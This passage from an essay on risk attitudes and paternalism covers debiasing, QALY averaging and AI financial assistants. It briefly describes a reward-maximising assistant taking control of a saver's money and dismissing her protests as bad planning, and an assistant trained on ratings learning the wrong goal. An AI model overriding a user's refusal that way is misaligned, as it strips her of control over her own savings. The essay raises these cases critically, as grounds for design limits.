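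In *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025) give a more general defence of correcting the means people choose to reach their goals. They distinguish terminal goals, such as a long and healthy life, from the simpler instrumental goals, such as eating more vegetables, that people use to manage daily decisions. In their example, Alfons eats fast food because his friends do. That may be his best choice at the time, but making the healthy option easier could still help him live longer, which he wants. Krautwurm and Wichardt admit that outsiders may misjudge a person's terminal goals, that people may resent the help, and that people rank their goals differently.

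This account of Alfons is plausible, but it gives the doctor no reason to prefer Treatment 2. Both treatments are ways of pursuing a long life, and knowing that the patient wants a long life isn't enough to decide which risks she should take for it.

According to Thoma, a means paternalist must know a person's ends and be able to pursue them better than the person would. Thoma doubts that debiasing meets either condition, even if expected utility theory is the right standard and prospect theory describes people accurately.

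### Whether the fitted utility measures her ends

The basic utility function covers only outcomes. If the patient minds the one-in-ten chance for its own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley would say, the doctor leaves out something she cares about when he removes the weights. He could add the chance to the description of the outcome, but he would first have to know that she cares about it.

An analyst may not be able to tell from a person's choices alone whether debiasing her preferences would help her. Thoma imagines two people who choose identically and therefore get the same fitted model. One cares only about how much money he ends up with, while the other also cares about the probability of avoiding any loss. Debiasing might help the first person, but it ignores something the second one wants.

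Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that some people may have good reasons to mind a loss more than they would welcome an equal gain, and they count those reasons as part of utility. They want to remove only the loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes in how someone describes the choice. Thoma replies that the two kinds of loss aversion are hard to separate in practice, and that assuming people's values can't depend on the description restricts what ends they can have.

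The practical point is more persuasive. A patient might want Treatment 1 when her doctor mentions the 10% who lose years, and Treatment 2 when he mentions the 90% who don't. She would probably not defend both answers. But the doctor would have to present the choice both ways to find this out, and the procedure is meant for cases in which he can't discuss it with her.

Even if a person cares only about outcomes, the shape of the fitted utility function may not match how much she values them. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants every cookie equally but, like Bob with his sure $50, is cautious about gambles. Expected utility theory can represent his caution only with a curved utility function. Prospect theory's basic utility function might also reflect some of it, and the analyst would then fail to remove that part and mistake it for a fact about how much he values cookies.

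Some evidence suggests this isn't a large problem. Thoma cites studies in which utilities fitted with prospect theory matched people's judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. But one of the studies used only gambles with two possible outcomes, both gains of money, which are very different from losses of years of life. The doctor can at least compare the fitted curve with this patient's statement that all years count equally, but an analyst who has only choice data from thousands of strangers can't make that check.

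### A cautious patient who satisfies every axiom

Thoma argues that even if the fitted function measures exactly how much the patient values each outcome, the doctor has no reason to maximise its average.

The Cookie Monster and his risk-neutral cousin, Cookie Aficionado, both want every cookie equally. When offered either 47 cookies or a coin flip between none and 100, the Cookie Monster takes the 47 and Cookie Aficionado takes the flip. Both can still satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory.

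The same is possible with the two treatments. Suppose a patient's preferences fit expected utility theory when we give losing x years the utility −x¹·²:

- Treatment 1: −2¹·² = −2.30
- Treatment 2: 0.1 × (−18¹·²) = −3.21

She prefers Treatment 1. Because she maximises the expectation of a utility function, her preferences satisfy every axiom, including independence and the sure-thing principle. She also avoids the conflicts that arose for the patient with r(p) = p². She accepts the free test, because taking it and acting on the result has an expected utility of −1.95. If she has recovered and must book a treatment in case her illness returns, which has a 10% chance of happening, she still chooses Treatment 1, because its expected utility is −0.23 and the alternative's is −0.32.

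She can still value every year equally, because the exponent of 1.2 can represent her caution. A realist about utility will object that she doesn't then maximise expected utility in the proper sense. The realist is asking her to be risk-neutral about value. The axioms don't require that, so he needs a separate argument, such as the one from accurate estimation or the one from the long run.

This objection is harder to answer than the one about measurement, because better data wouldn't help. Thoma grants that the patient with r(p) = p² is irrational, since her preferences violate expected utility theory. But debiasing treats the whole effect of her risk weighting as a mistake, as if she had tried to be risk-neutral and failed. Thoma thinks it unlikely that everyone is trying to be risk-neutral, because people's attitudes to risk vary so much. If the patient corrected her own preferences, she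 might well remain cautious.

A means paternalist could reply that risk neutrality is at least one permissible way for a person to pursue her ends, so imposing it does her no harm. Thoma compares this to making someone take a different road from the one she had chosen when both lead equally well to her destination. Redirecting her doesn't thwart her goal, but it doesn't help her reach it either, so the paternalist has no reason to interfere.

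This is consistent with Thoma's lettuce example, in which a friend who shops for you needn't copy your habit of taking the lettuce on the left. You have left that choice to your friend, whereas the person on the road is overriding a choice you have already made. The objection to debiasing is therefore strongest when the patient is awake and asking for Treatment 1, and weaker when she is unconscious and has left no instruction, because the doctor then has to use some attitude to risk and isn't overruling a decision.

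### The smallest correction

An analyst who thinks people should maximise expected utility can still interfere less with a person's preferences than debiasing does. Thoma suggests finding the expected utility model that best fits the person's existing preferences, and correcting those preferences only where they depart from it.

The patient with r(p) = p² wants Treatment 1 if she is ill, but would book Treatment 2 against a 10% chance of relapse. No expected utility model allows both preferences, so the analyst must change one. She prefers Treatment 1 when ill by the equivalent of 1.42 years, but prefers booking Treatment 2 by only about 0.02 years, or eight days. Changing the booking is therefore the smaller correction. The utility function −x¹·² gives this result, whereas debiasing keeps the booking and reverses her much stronger preference for Treatment 1 when ill.

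Which model is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. If he counted reversed choices and ignored how strong each preference was, the two corrections would tie, because each reverses one choice. With a longer list of choices, his result could depend on which gambles he happened to ask about. Thoma's alternative is still easier to defend to the patient, because the analyst is at least trying to stay near what she chose. If he can ask her how she would resolve the conflict, he should do that instead, and then he hardly needs a paternalist policy.

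### Judging welfare by a person's own risk weighting

Other economists, such as Harrison and Ross (2023) in *Models of Risk Preferences*, recommend evaluating choices with each person's own estimated risk weighting, unless the analyst has an explicit and well-motivated reason to use expected utility as the standard. They estimate the weighting with *rank-dependent utility*, the family of models that includes Buchak's formula.

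They have stopped using cumulative prospect theory altogether, partly because of an experiment in Harrison and Swarthout's *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*. Hundreds of participants made many choices with real payments, including choices that involved losses. Rank-dependent utility best described more participants than any other model, expected utility theory came second, and prospect theory did poorly. Prospect theory predicts that someone who has $60 and might lose $20 will focus on the loss of $20, but participants tended to think about the $40 they would have left. An earlier paper, *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications* (2017), also concludes that most of what looks like loss aversion is probability weighting. If so, debiasing starts from the wrong description of most people.

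Whether buying insurance makes a person better off can depend on whether her risk weighting is kept or removed. Suppose someone values every dollar equally, has r(p) = p² and faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000. By her own risk weighting, full cover is worth 0.19 × 1,000 = $190 to her, so buying it for $150 leaves her $40 better off. After debiasing, the cover is worth $100, and an analyst would conclude that buying it makes her $50 worse off.

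Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, made this kind of calculation in a laboratory. They estimated each participant's risk preferences from one set of choices, then separately offered insurance against losses with known probabilities. For each decision, they compared the premium with what the policy was worth to that participant. They found that participants gave up large benefits by making the wrong decisions about insurance. The number of people who bought a policy was also a poor measure of whether it made them better off, although researchers often use it to judge insurance schemes in poor countries.

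So an analyst who leaves people's risk attitudes in their preferences doesn't have to approve of everything they choose. A cautious person who turns down the $150 policy has made a mistake by her own standard, and an adviser could tell her so without asking her to be less cautious.

In the insurance experiment, Harrison and Ng used expected utility theory for anyone whose choices gave no statistically significant evidence of probability weighting. Brian Monroe later showed in simulations that this can distort the results, mainly by misstating the size of a person's gain or loss and less often by mistaking one for the other. A person may weight probabilities but choose too erratically for a test to detect it. Harrison and Ross therefore recommend using the rank-dependent model for everyone, even people who seem to fit expected utility theory.

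The three methods give the patient with r(p) = p² different advice:

| Method | She is ill now | Her illness has a 10% chance of returning |
|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| Closest expected utility model | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Her own risk weighting | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |

An analyst who keeps the weighting needn't decide whether it reflects a desire about chances or a way of pursuing other desires. But he also keeps it if it comes from a false belief or bad arithmetic. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, recognise that people's perceptions of risk may differ from expert assessments, so an analyst needs evidence about beliefs as well as choices.

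A calculated loss of welfare does not settle whether anyone should intervene. *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (Harrison and Ross, 2017) uses the example of a consulting project for an investment bank, and concludes that decisions about intervening need ethical judgement of the particular case.

### Averaging in health policy

Public health bodies can remove people's risk attitudes without measuring them. Agencies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compare treatments by their expected cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). To decide how much to discount a year in poor health, researchers often use the *time trade-off* method, which asks people how much time in perfect health would be as good as a longer period with a given condition. If someone finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with the condition,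 each year with it counts as 0.8 of a QALY.

These questions involve no gamble, and analysts then average the possible QALYs, so the calculation leaves out the public's attitudes to risk. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, objects that agencies that defer to the public about the value of health have no good reason to ignore its attitudes to risk.

In one of Thoma's examples, two treatments for the same condition cost the same. Treatment A gives each patient 2 QALYs for certain, while Treatment B gives each a 50% chance of 5 QALYs and a 50% chance of none. The standard method ranks B higher because it gives 2.5 QALYs on average. But if every patient had the risk function r(p) = p², each would value B at only 0.5² × 5 = 1.25 and prefer A.

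Thoma also cites a 1997 study of men with an enlarged prostate, which compared immediate surgery with watchful waiting. For an otherwise healthy 70-year-old, surgery gave more QALYs on average. When the researchers assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, waiting was the better option, because the immediate dangers of surgery then counted for more. An agency that funded only surgery because it gave more QALYs on average could force many patients to take a risk they would rather avoid.

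The usual defence is that individual risks cancel out in a large population. Among 10,000 patients, Treatment A produces 20,000 QALYs and Treatment B about 25,000, with almost no chance that B will produce fewer than A. Thoma replies that a large population removes the risk to the total but not the risk to each patient, and about half the patients will get nothing from B. If population health matters because it is good for individual people, a nearly certain total doesn't show that B is a suitable way to pursue each person's health.

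That answers the claim that individual risk is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that risk should outweigh 5,000 QALYs. The example also favours Thoma, because the costs are equal and everyone affected prefers A. But agencies also use cost per QALY to divide money between groups of patients. If an agency paid extra for certainty because one group was cautious, it might have less to spend on another group. Members of that other group could reasonably object that they were losing years of life to spare other people a risk.

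Thoma rejects two other defences of averaging. Analysts can't leave attitudes to risk for policymakers to consider later, because policymakers need the analysts' information about individual risks to do so. And even if an agency may use any rational attitude to risk and has no duty to defer to patients' attitudes, it still needs a reason to choose neutrality. Without one, Thoma thinks the patients' own attitudes are a less arbitrary default.

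One remedy is to adjust QALYs for risk. In the prostate study, researchers first measured the value of health without gambles, then applied a curved utility function to represent caution. A more recent method, generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), is very similar. Analysts could use the population's average attitude to risk or test a range of reasonable attitudes. If the best treatment varied within that range, the agency could fund several treatments and let patients and their doctors choose. But Thoma notes that these methods are more complex and don't cover attitudes to risk about length of life, which is the only thing at stake in choosing between Treatments 1 and 2.

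Thoma's simpler proposal is to publish the individual risks alongside the averages. NICE already requires analysts to report how likely a treatment is to be the most cost-effective for the population, but not how widely the results may vary for each patient. For the two treatments, a report would give the average loss as 2 years with Treatment 1 and 1.8 years with Treatment 2, and would state that one in ten patients given Treatment 2 loses 18 years. Policymakers could then decide whether an average gain of ten weeks justifies withdrawing Treatment 1 from patients who would choose it.

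## When an AI assistant may override a person's risk attitude

An AI assistant that manages a user's money has to decide how much risk to take on the user's behalf, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient. The assistant may have a much longer record of the user's past choices than the doctor has of the patient's, and it can act many times without consulting the user. Its designers also decide how it treats risk for everyone who uses it.

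Suppose such an assistant looks after a saver's retirement account and can put the money in one of two funds:

- Safe fund: she retires with $160,000 for certain.
- Stock fund: she has an even chance of retiring with $100,000 or $300,000.

The stock fund pays $200,000 on average. The saver could live on $100,000, values each dollar beyond that equally, and has always taken the safe option in choices like this. If her risk function is r(p) = p², the stock fund is worth 100,000 + 0.25 × 200,000 = $150,000 to her, so she prefers the safe fund.

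### Where a learning system puts her caution

Computer scientists use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what people want from what they do. The system looks for a *reward function*, which scores what might happen by how much the person wants it. It also needs a model of how she gets from rewards to choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a *planner*. Their planner includes any false beliefs she has. If we separate those out, the system could put the saver's caution in three places:

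| Place | What the system infers | What it does when it acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | She wants money, but dislikes this gamble by the equivalent of $50,000 | Values the stock fund at $150,000 and buys the safe fund |
| Planner | She wants only money, but gives a 50% chance a weight of 25% | Drops her weighting, values the stock fund at $200,000 and buys it |
| Beliefs | She wants only money, but thinks the chance of $300,000 is 25% | Uses its own estimate, and buys the stock fund if that is above 30% |

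All three explain why she picks the safe fund. Putting her caution in the reward fits Stefánsson and Bradley's view that risk attitudes are desires. Putting it in her beliefs fits the version of the quasi-epistemic view on which she has the probability wrong. Putting it in the planner fits Buchak's view that caution is a way of pursuing one's ends, but it fits equally well with the view that she knows the odds and misjudges what the gamble is worth. A system that simply maximises the expected reward drops the planner, much as debiasing does, so it discards her caution whether that caution is a reasonable strategy or a mistake.

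*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) points out that AI design usually produces risk neutrality. Designers specify a goal, then build or train the system to maximise its expected success in achieving that goal. If they want an assistant to respect the saver's strategy, they must build her weighting into the assistant's own decision rule, because predicting her caution does not by itself make the assistant act cautiously.

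The planner and the beliefs lead to the same purchase here, but they give the assistant different reasons to talk to her. If she has the odds wrong, telling her the right ones should change her mind. She might also know something the assistant doesn't, for instance that she will have to withdraw the money early, when the stock fund is more likely to be down. If she already agrees with the assistant about the odds, neither reason applies.

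A designer can also go wrong by building a person's caution into the reward. The system might explain her choices with a curved utility function for money instead of a dislike of gambles. On such a curve, going from $100,000 to $160,000 is worth more to her than going from $160,000 to $300,000. Suppose a harder job would certainly raise her pension from $160,000 to $300,000, and she would dislike the extra work as much as she would value going from $100,000 to $160,000. She should take the job, but an assistant that relied on the curve would advise her to turn it down. It would be treating a cautious person like Bob as if she were Alice, who has little use for more money.

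### Why her choices may not settle the placement

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that data about a person's behaviour can't by itself tell the assistant whether her risk attitude belongs to her values or her reasoning. Even if a system can predict everything she will do, any reward function fits her behaviour perfectly if the system is free to choose the planner, the process that turns a reward function into actions. The saver might want money and pursue it cautiously, want to be poor and plan very badly, want nothing and act purely from habit, or want to do exactly what she does. Whichever policy the assistant follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

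When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Assuming a reasonable programming language, habit is among the simplest explanations of the saver's behaviour, because it adds almost nothing to a description of that behaviour. The explanation that she wants to be poor is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to spell out her biases in detail. They argue for this informally, partly on the grounds that people disagree about what is rational, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did about Allais's lotteries.

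They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation. Some are easy to accept, such as a designer's assumption that the saver doesn't want to be poor. But ruling out absurd explanations doesn't help much with risk, because people really do have false beliefs, cautious strategies and desires about chances.

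Buchak's theorem still assumes that the saver's preferences meet its conditions and that she cares only about final outcomes. It also doesn't distinguish caution from consistent pessimism about the odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe one later attempt to find useful assumptions, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, which was submitted to a 2019 conference. The paper assumes that people are close to *noisily rational*, meaning that they make random mistakes but make worse ones less often. It also assumes that the system can first learn how people plan from examples in which it knows what they want.

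Assuming that people are nearly rational and learning from labelled examples may both help a system account for ordinary biases, but both methods come close to assuming whether caution is part of a person's values or their reasoning. Random mistakes don't explain why a saver always plays safe, so a system that assumes she is nearly rational has a reason to attribute her caution to the reward. Learning from examples requires someone to label what people want in them. If a designer labels a set of gambles only with the sums of money at stake, the system has to attribute any caution to the planner or to people's beliefs.

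The assistant can learn more by finding out how the saver reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet while playing poker against Bob. She might want his money and believe from the cards that she has the better hand, or she might want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the steps in her reasoning would. An assistant can't inspect the saver's reasoning directly, but it can ask her the questions the doctor asked his patient.

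### Measuring a user's attitude to risk

Her answers may depend on how and when the assistant asks. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed methods of measuring risk attitudes and found that experiments with hypothetical lotteries are especially unreliable. Different experimental methods don't rank people in the same order from most to least cautious. People are much more cautious when they sell lotteries than when they buy them, and the results vary with the size of the prizes and with whether the experimenter describes outcomes as gains or losses.

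Asking people how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, the answers gave a fairly reliable picture of people's general tendencies. Willingness to take risks in one area of life, such as driving or health, correlated at about 0.5 with willingness in another. One underlying trait seemed to explain only about 60% of the variation, so someone who arrives late for flights may still be careful with her pension.

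Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting by asking users one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorting them into five broad classes. In their example, an assistant would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest users there one hour before. The assistant could then adjust to each user's behaviour in one area without applying that adjustment to other areas.

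Even this may be too precise. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used data on 171 people in Basel and Berlin who rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, about six months apart, on a similar scale. Between the two ratings, 36% of them moved by two points or more. Clatterbuck and colleagues' classes are only two or three points wide, so most of those who moved that far would have changed class. A question about risk in general may give steadier answers. The two financial ratings correlated at 0.57, while the correlation for measures of stated willingness to take risks averaged 0.68 in the same study.

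In a larger American panel of 3,712 households, 41% chose a different answer from the same four options two years later. The two interviews came before and after the 2008 financial crisis, so some people had probably become more or less cautious, while others may have changed their answer without becoming either.

An assistant that averages several of the saver's answers is trying to find out how cautious she is, not to correct her caution as debiasing would.

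### A proxy for the user or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of assistant. A *proxy* represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk, just as a personal assistant who writes her emails should write roughly what she would. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to good results, and its developer chooses its attitude to risk or lets users choose from a few options. They associate proxies with the view that people care about risk for its own sake, and tools with the view that risk attitudes are strategies.

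They give three main reasons to calibrate an assistant to its user:

- It represents her more faithfully.
- If she cares about risk itself, exposing her to more or less than she accepts harms her.
- She is more likely to trust an assistant that takes the risks she would take.

On the other hand, some users are reckless, and developers share responsibility for what their assistants do. A risk attitude different from the user's own might also get her more of what she wants. These reasons, along with the problems of measuring risk attitudes, lead Clatterbuck and colleagues to prefer tools, though they also describe compromises, such as copying the user's attitude only within limits.

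Their model is the menu of funds in a workplace pension. In one investment company's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and about $892,000 in an aggressive one. At worst, the conservative portfolio would have lost 14% and the aggressive one 44%. A saver can choose between these portfolios without knowing anything about risk functions.

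Offering a user a menu of options with different risks is a good way to get a meaningful answer from her, but it also defers to her, because she picks the risk. The assistant still needs a policy for users who don't pick. Calling an assistant a tool doesn't permit it to ignore a choice the user has made, just as a broker may not bet a client's savings without permission.

Copying a saver's attitude to risk isn't straightforward, because she may be cautious both about each year's return and about how much she will have when she retires. If she makes the safe choice every year, she will almost certainly end up with less than if she had taken some risks, so the assistant has to decide which caution to follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on users' ratings may learn the wrong one. If the saver rates it highly whenever her balance doesn't fall, it will learn to keep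 the balance steady, even if that leaves her with less at retirement than she wants.

### One saver or a million

Thoma raises a different question about proxies, the *moral proxy problem* of whom an artificial agent is choosing for. It could be acting for the individual who uses it or would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of such agents behave.

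In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. But an AI designer's system might face 100 independent choices of this kind. Always choosing the second accident would save 150 people on average, while always choosing the first would save 100. The chance that the riskier policy saves fewer people is below 0.5%, so the cautious policy looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

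Both perspectives have drawbacks. If designers copy the caution of individual coordinators, more people will almost certainly die. If they impose risk neutrality, companies or governments take over decisions on which reasonable people differ, and users have to live with the results of risks they wouldn't have taken. Thoma doesn't say which perspective is right in general, but argues that designers must pick one for each use, because the two can require different programs. Splitting responsibility between users and designers doesn't avoid the choice, since each could fairly object to being blamed for a decision that made sense only from the other's position.

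The designer's argument is weaker for savings because it depends on independent risks, and a million savers in the same stock fund share a single risk. If the fund does badly, they all retire with $100,000. A designer with the saver's risk function would therefore prefer the safe fund for a million identical savers, just as the saver does for herself. Savers who retire in different years would face partly separate risks, but the lucky ones wouldn't share their gains with the rest.

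The argument works better for small, frequent choices that all affect the same person, such as whether to buy a warranty for each appliance she owns. In these cases, the assistant can show her that a bolder policy will probably leave her better off.

### What AI advisers do with a stated tolerance

Recent studies suggest that language models usually follow what a client says about risk very closely. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave 1,000 invented client profiles to GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, and asked each model to build portfolios from 20 products. They fitted simpler statistical models to see which facts about a client best predicted the advice. For most models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. The largest version of GPT-5.4 used the facts more evenly.

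Bakshi and colleagues tested seven newer models from five companies in October 2026. They described 800 real American households to the models and changed only the answer to the question about risk, using the two answers each household had given two years apart. When a household's answer had changed, the share of savings the models recommended putting in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating the same request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. In a separate test on a scale from 0 to 10, two of the models recommended no stocks for every client who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth.

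Human advisers seem to react less than language models to declared risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Matthias Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to it as that of human advisers. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes similar findings and substantial randomness in the models' answers.

If a user says nothing about risk, the model's default attitude applies. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that these defaults differ between models. Gemini's was moderately risk-tolerant and very consistent, Llama's was more cautious, and GPT's was moderately aggressive but the most variable.

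To judge how far advice should move, Bakshi and colleagues used a formula from the theory of psychological testing. It gives the share of a change in someone's answer that an adviser should treat as a real difference in attitude:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. In the American panel, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is about 0.33. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this λ would justify. The comparison assumes that the models' advice in prompts describing the answer as very reliable reflects their standard for how advice should depend on attitude. It also treats every change of answer as noise. If the answers were much more reliable (ρ = 0.8), the advice would still move 8% to 50% more than justified.

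When the researchers added a line warning that the answer was unreliable, most of the models gave steadier advice, but they also moved cautious clients towards an ordinary mixed portfolio. Clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. This might correct a mistake if a client had ticked the wrong box, but if she meant her answer, the adviser would be overriding her.

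Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better than the warning. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer differed by one step from her previous one. When the models advised at once, this difference moved their advice by 33.5 points on average. When they asked about it first and the client said she had picked the wrong answer, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When she said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly more than it had without the question. Real clients will answer less clearly than scripted ones, but unlike the warning, the same question worked both for clients who had made a mistake and for those who meant the change.

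Financial regulators already require advisers to give suitable advice. Ross and Lo say this means a recommendation must reflect a client's age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash as well as her risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues separate willingness to take risks, which is for the client to state, from capacity to take them, which depends on her circumstances. They also cite European Securities and Markets Authority guidelines (2022) that require advisers to collect reliable information and check that it is consistent.

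The saver's capacity for loss can give the assistant reason to override her eagerness for risk, but not her caution. If she couldn't live on $100,000, the stock fund would be a poor recommendation even if she were eager to buy it. But if she could afford a loss, it wouldn't follow that she ought to risk one.

### What the assistant may do for the saver

Suppose the assistant is sure that the saver can afford either result. What it may do then depends on what her caution is:

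| If her caution is | Inform | Ask | Recommend | Set a default | Act against her stated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A desire about chances | Yes | Would she mind the gamble even if it paid off? | Safe fund | Safe fund | No |
| An instrumental strategy | Yes | Should it invest as she would? | Either, with reasons | Safe fund, unless she wants a bolder manager | No |
| An attitude she disowns | Yes | How much bolder does she want to be? | What she would choose with the attitude she wants | The same, if she has agreed to it | Only on her own earlier instruction |
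| A false belief | Yes, before anything else | What does she think the odds are? | Stock fund, if the evidence is good | Stock fund, if it can't reach her | No, but it may pause to check |

If she cares about the chances themselves, the safe fund is better for her as long as avoiding the gamble is worth more than $40,000 to her. The assistant should check whether she just dreads the monthly statements. If she does, it could send them less often.

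If her caution is a strategy, the assistant may tell her that the stock fund pays $40,000 more on average, but not that the safe fund is a mistake. When she has left the choice to the assistant, concern for her wellbeing doesn't require it to copy her caution. The safe fund is still the better default, because people who hand over an account usually expect the manager to run it much as they did. The assistant should tell her what the default is and make it easy to change.

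Suppose instead that she wishes she were bolder. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, she would value the stock fund at about $170,700 and choose it, as she would with any exponent below about 1.74. A modest wish to be bolder is therefore enough to change her choice of fund, though it wasn't enough to change the patient's choice of treatment. She might also tell the assistant in advance to refuse if the market falls and she panics and asks to sell. The assistant would then be following her own instruction by refusing. If she later withdraws the instruction itself, the assistant should normally obey, unless she had also agreed to a waiting period.

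A saver who thinks the chance of $300,000 is 25% should value the stock fund at $200,000 once she accepts that the chance is 50%. But nobody can work out the chances for the next twenty years of stock returns by counting past cases, as the doctor can with patients, and Ross and Lo note that experts disagree about expected returns. The assistant should show her its evidence and how uncertain it is. It may delay her order until it is sure she has seen this, as Mill would hold a man back from a damaged bridge. If she understands the evidence and still wants the safe fund, the assistant should buy it.

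The assistant will often not know which of the four accounts applies, and more than one may apply at once. It can begin by informing her and asking her questions, which is permissible in every case. Moving her money after she has said no is much harder to justify, because none of the accounts supports it without an earlier instruction from her.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is less than fully rational, a system built only to maximise the reward it infers can expect to do better by her reward function by taking control of her behaviour. If an assistant attributes a saver's caution to bad planning rather than to her values, it expects to earn her $40,000 by buying a stock fund, and it can explain her protests as more bad planning. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework leaves out self-determination. Designers therefore need to add her right to refuse as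 a separate limit on the assistant, because it won't find that right by inferring her rewards more accurately.

### Harm to other people

Everything so far assumes that only the saver bears the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe someone who hates being late and whose self-driving car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to make sure she arrives on time. The speeding fits her caution about being late, but it endangers people who never agreed to the risk. A developer can forbid the speeding whether her caution is a desire, a strategy or a mistake.

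The saver's investments could affect other people too. Her husband may depend on the same account, in which case her own willingness to gamble with it isn't enough to justify the risk. If many people used assistants much bolder than themselves, prices might rise, and cautious buyers might have to take risks they dislike to keep up. Many similar systems can also act at the same moment, and Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs. Cautious assistants could cause similar trouble if thousands of them sold after the same fall in prices.

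Regulators could reasonably limit how fast AI assistants sell investments, even if every user wanted to sell at once. That would protect other investors from a crash, but it would not be a reason to move a saver out of her safe fund.
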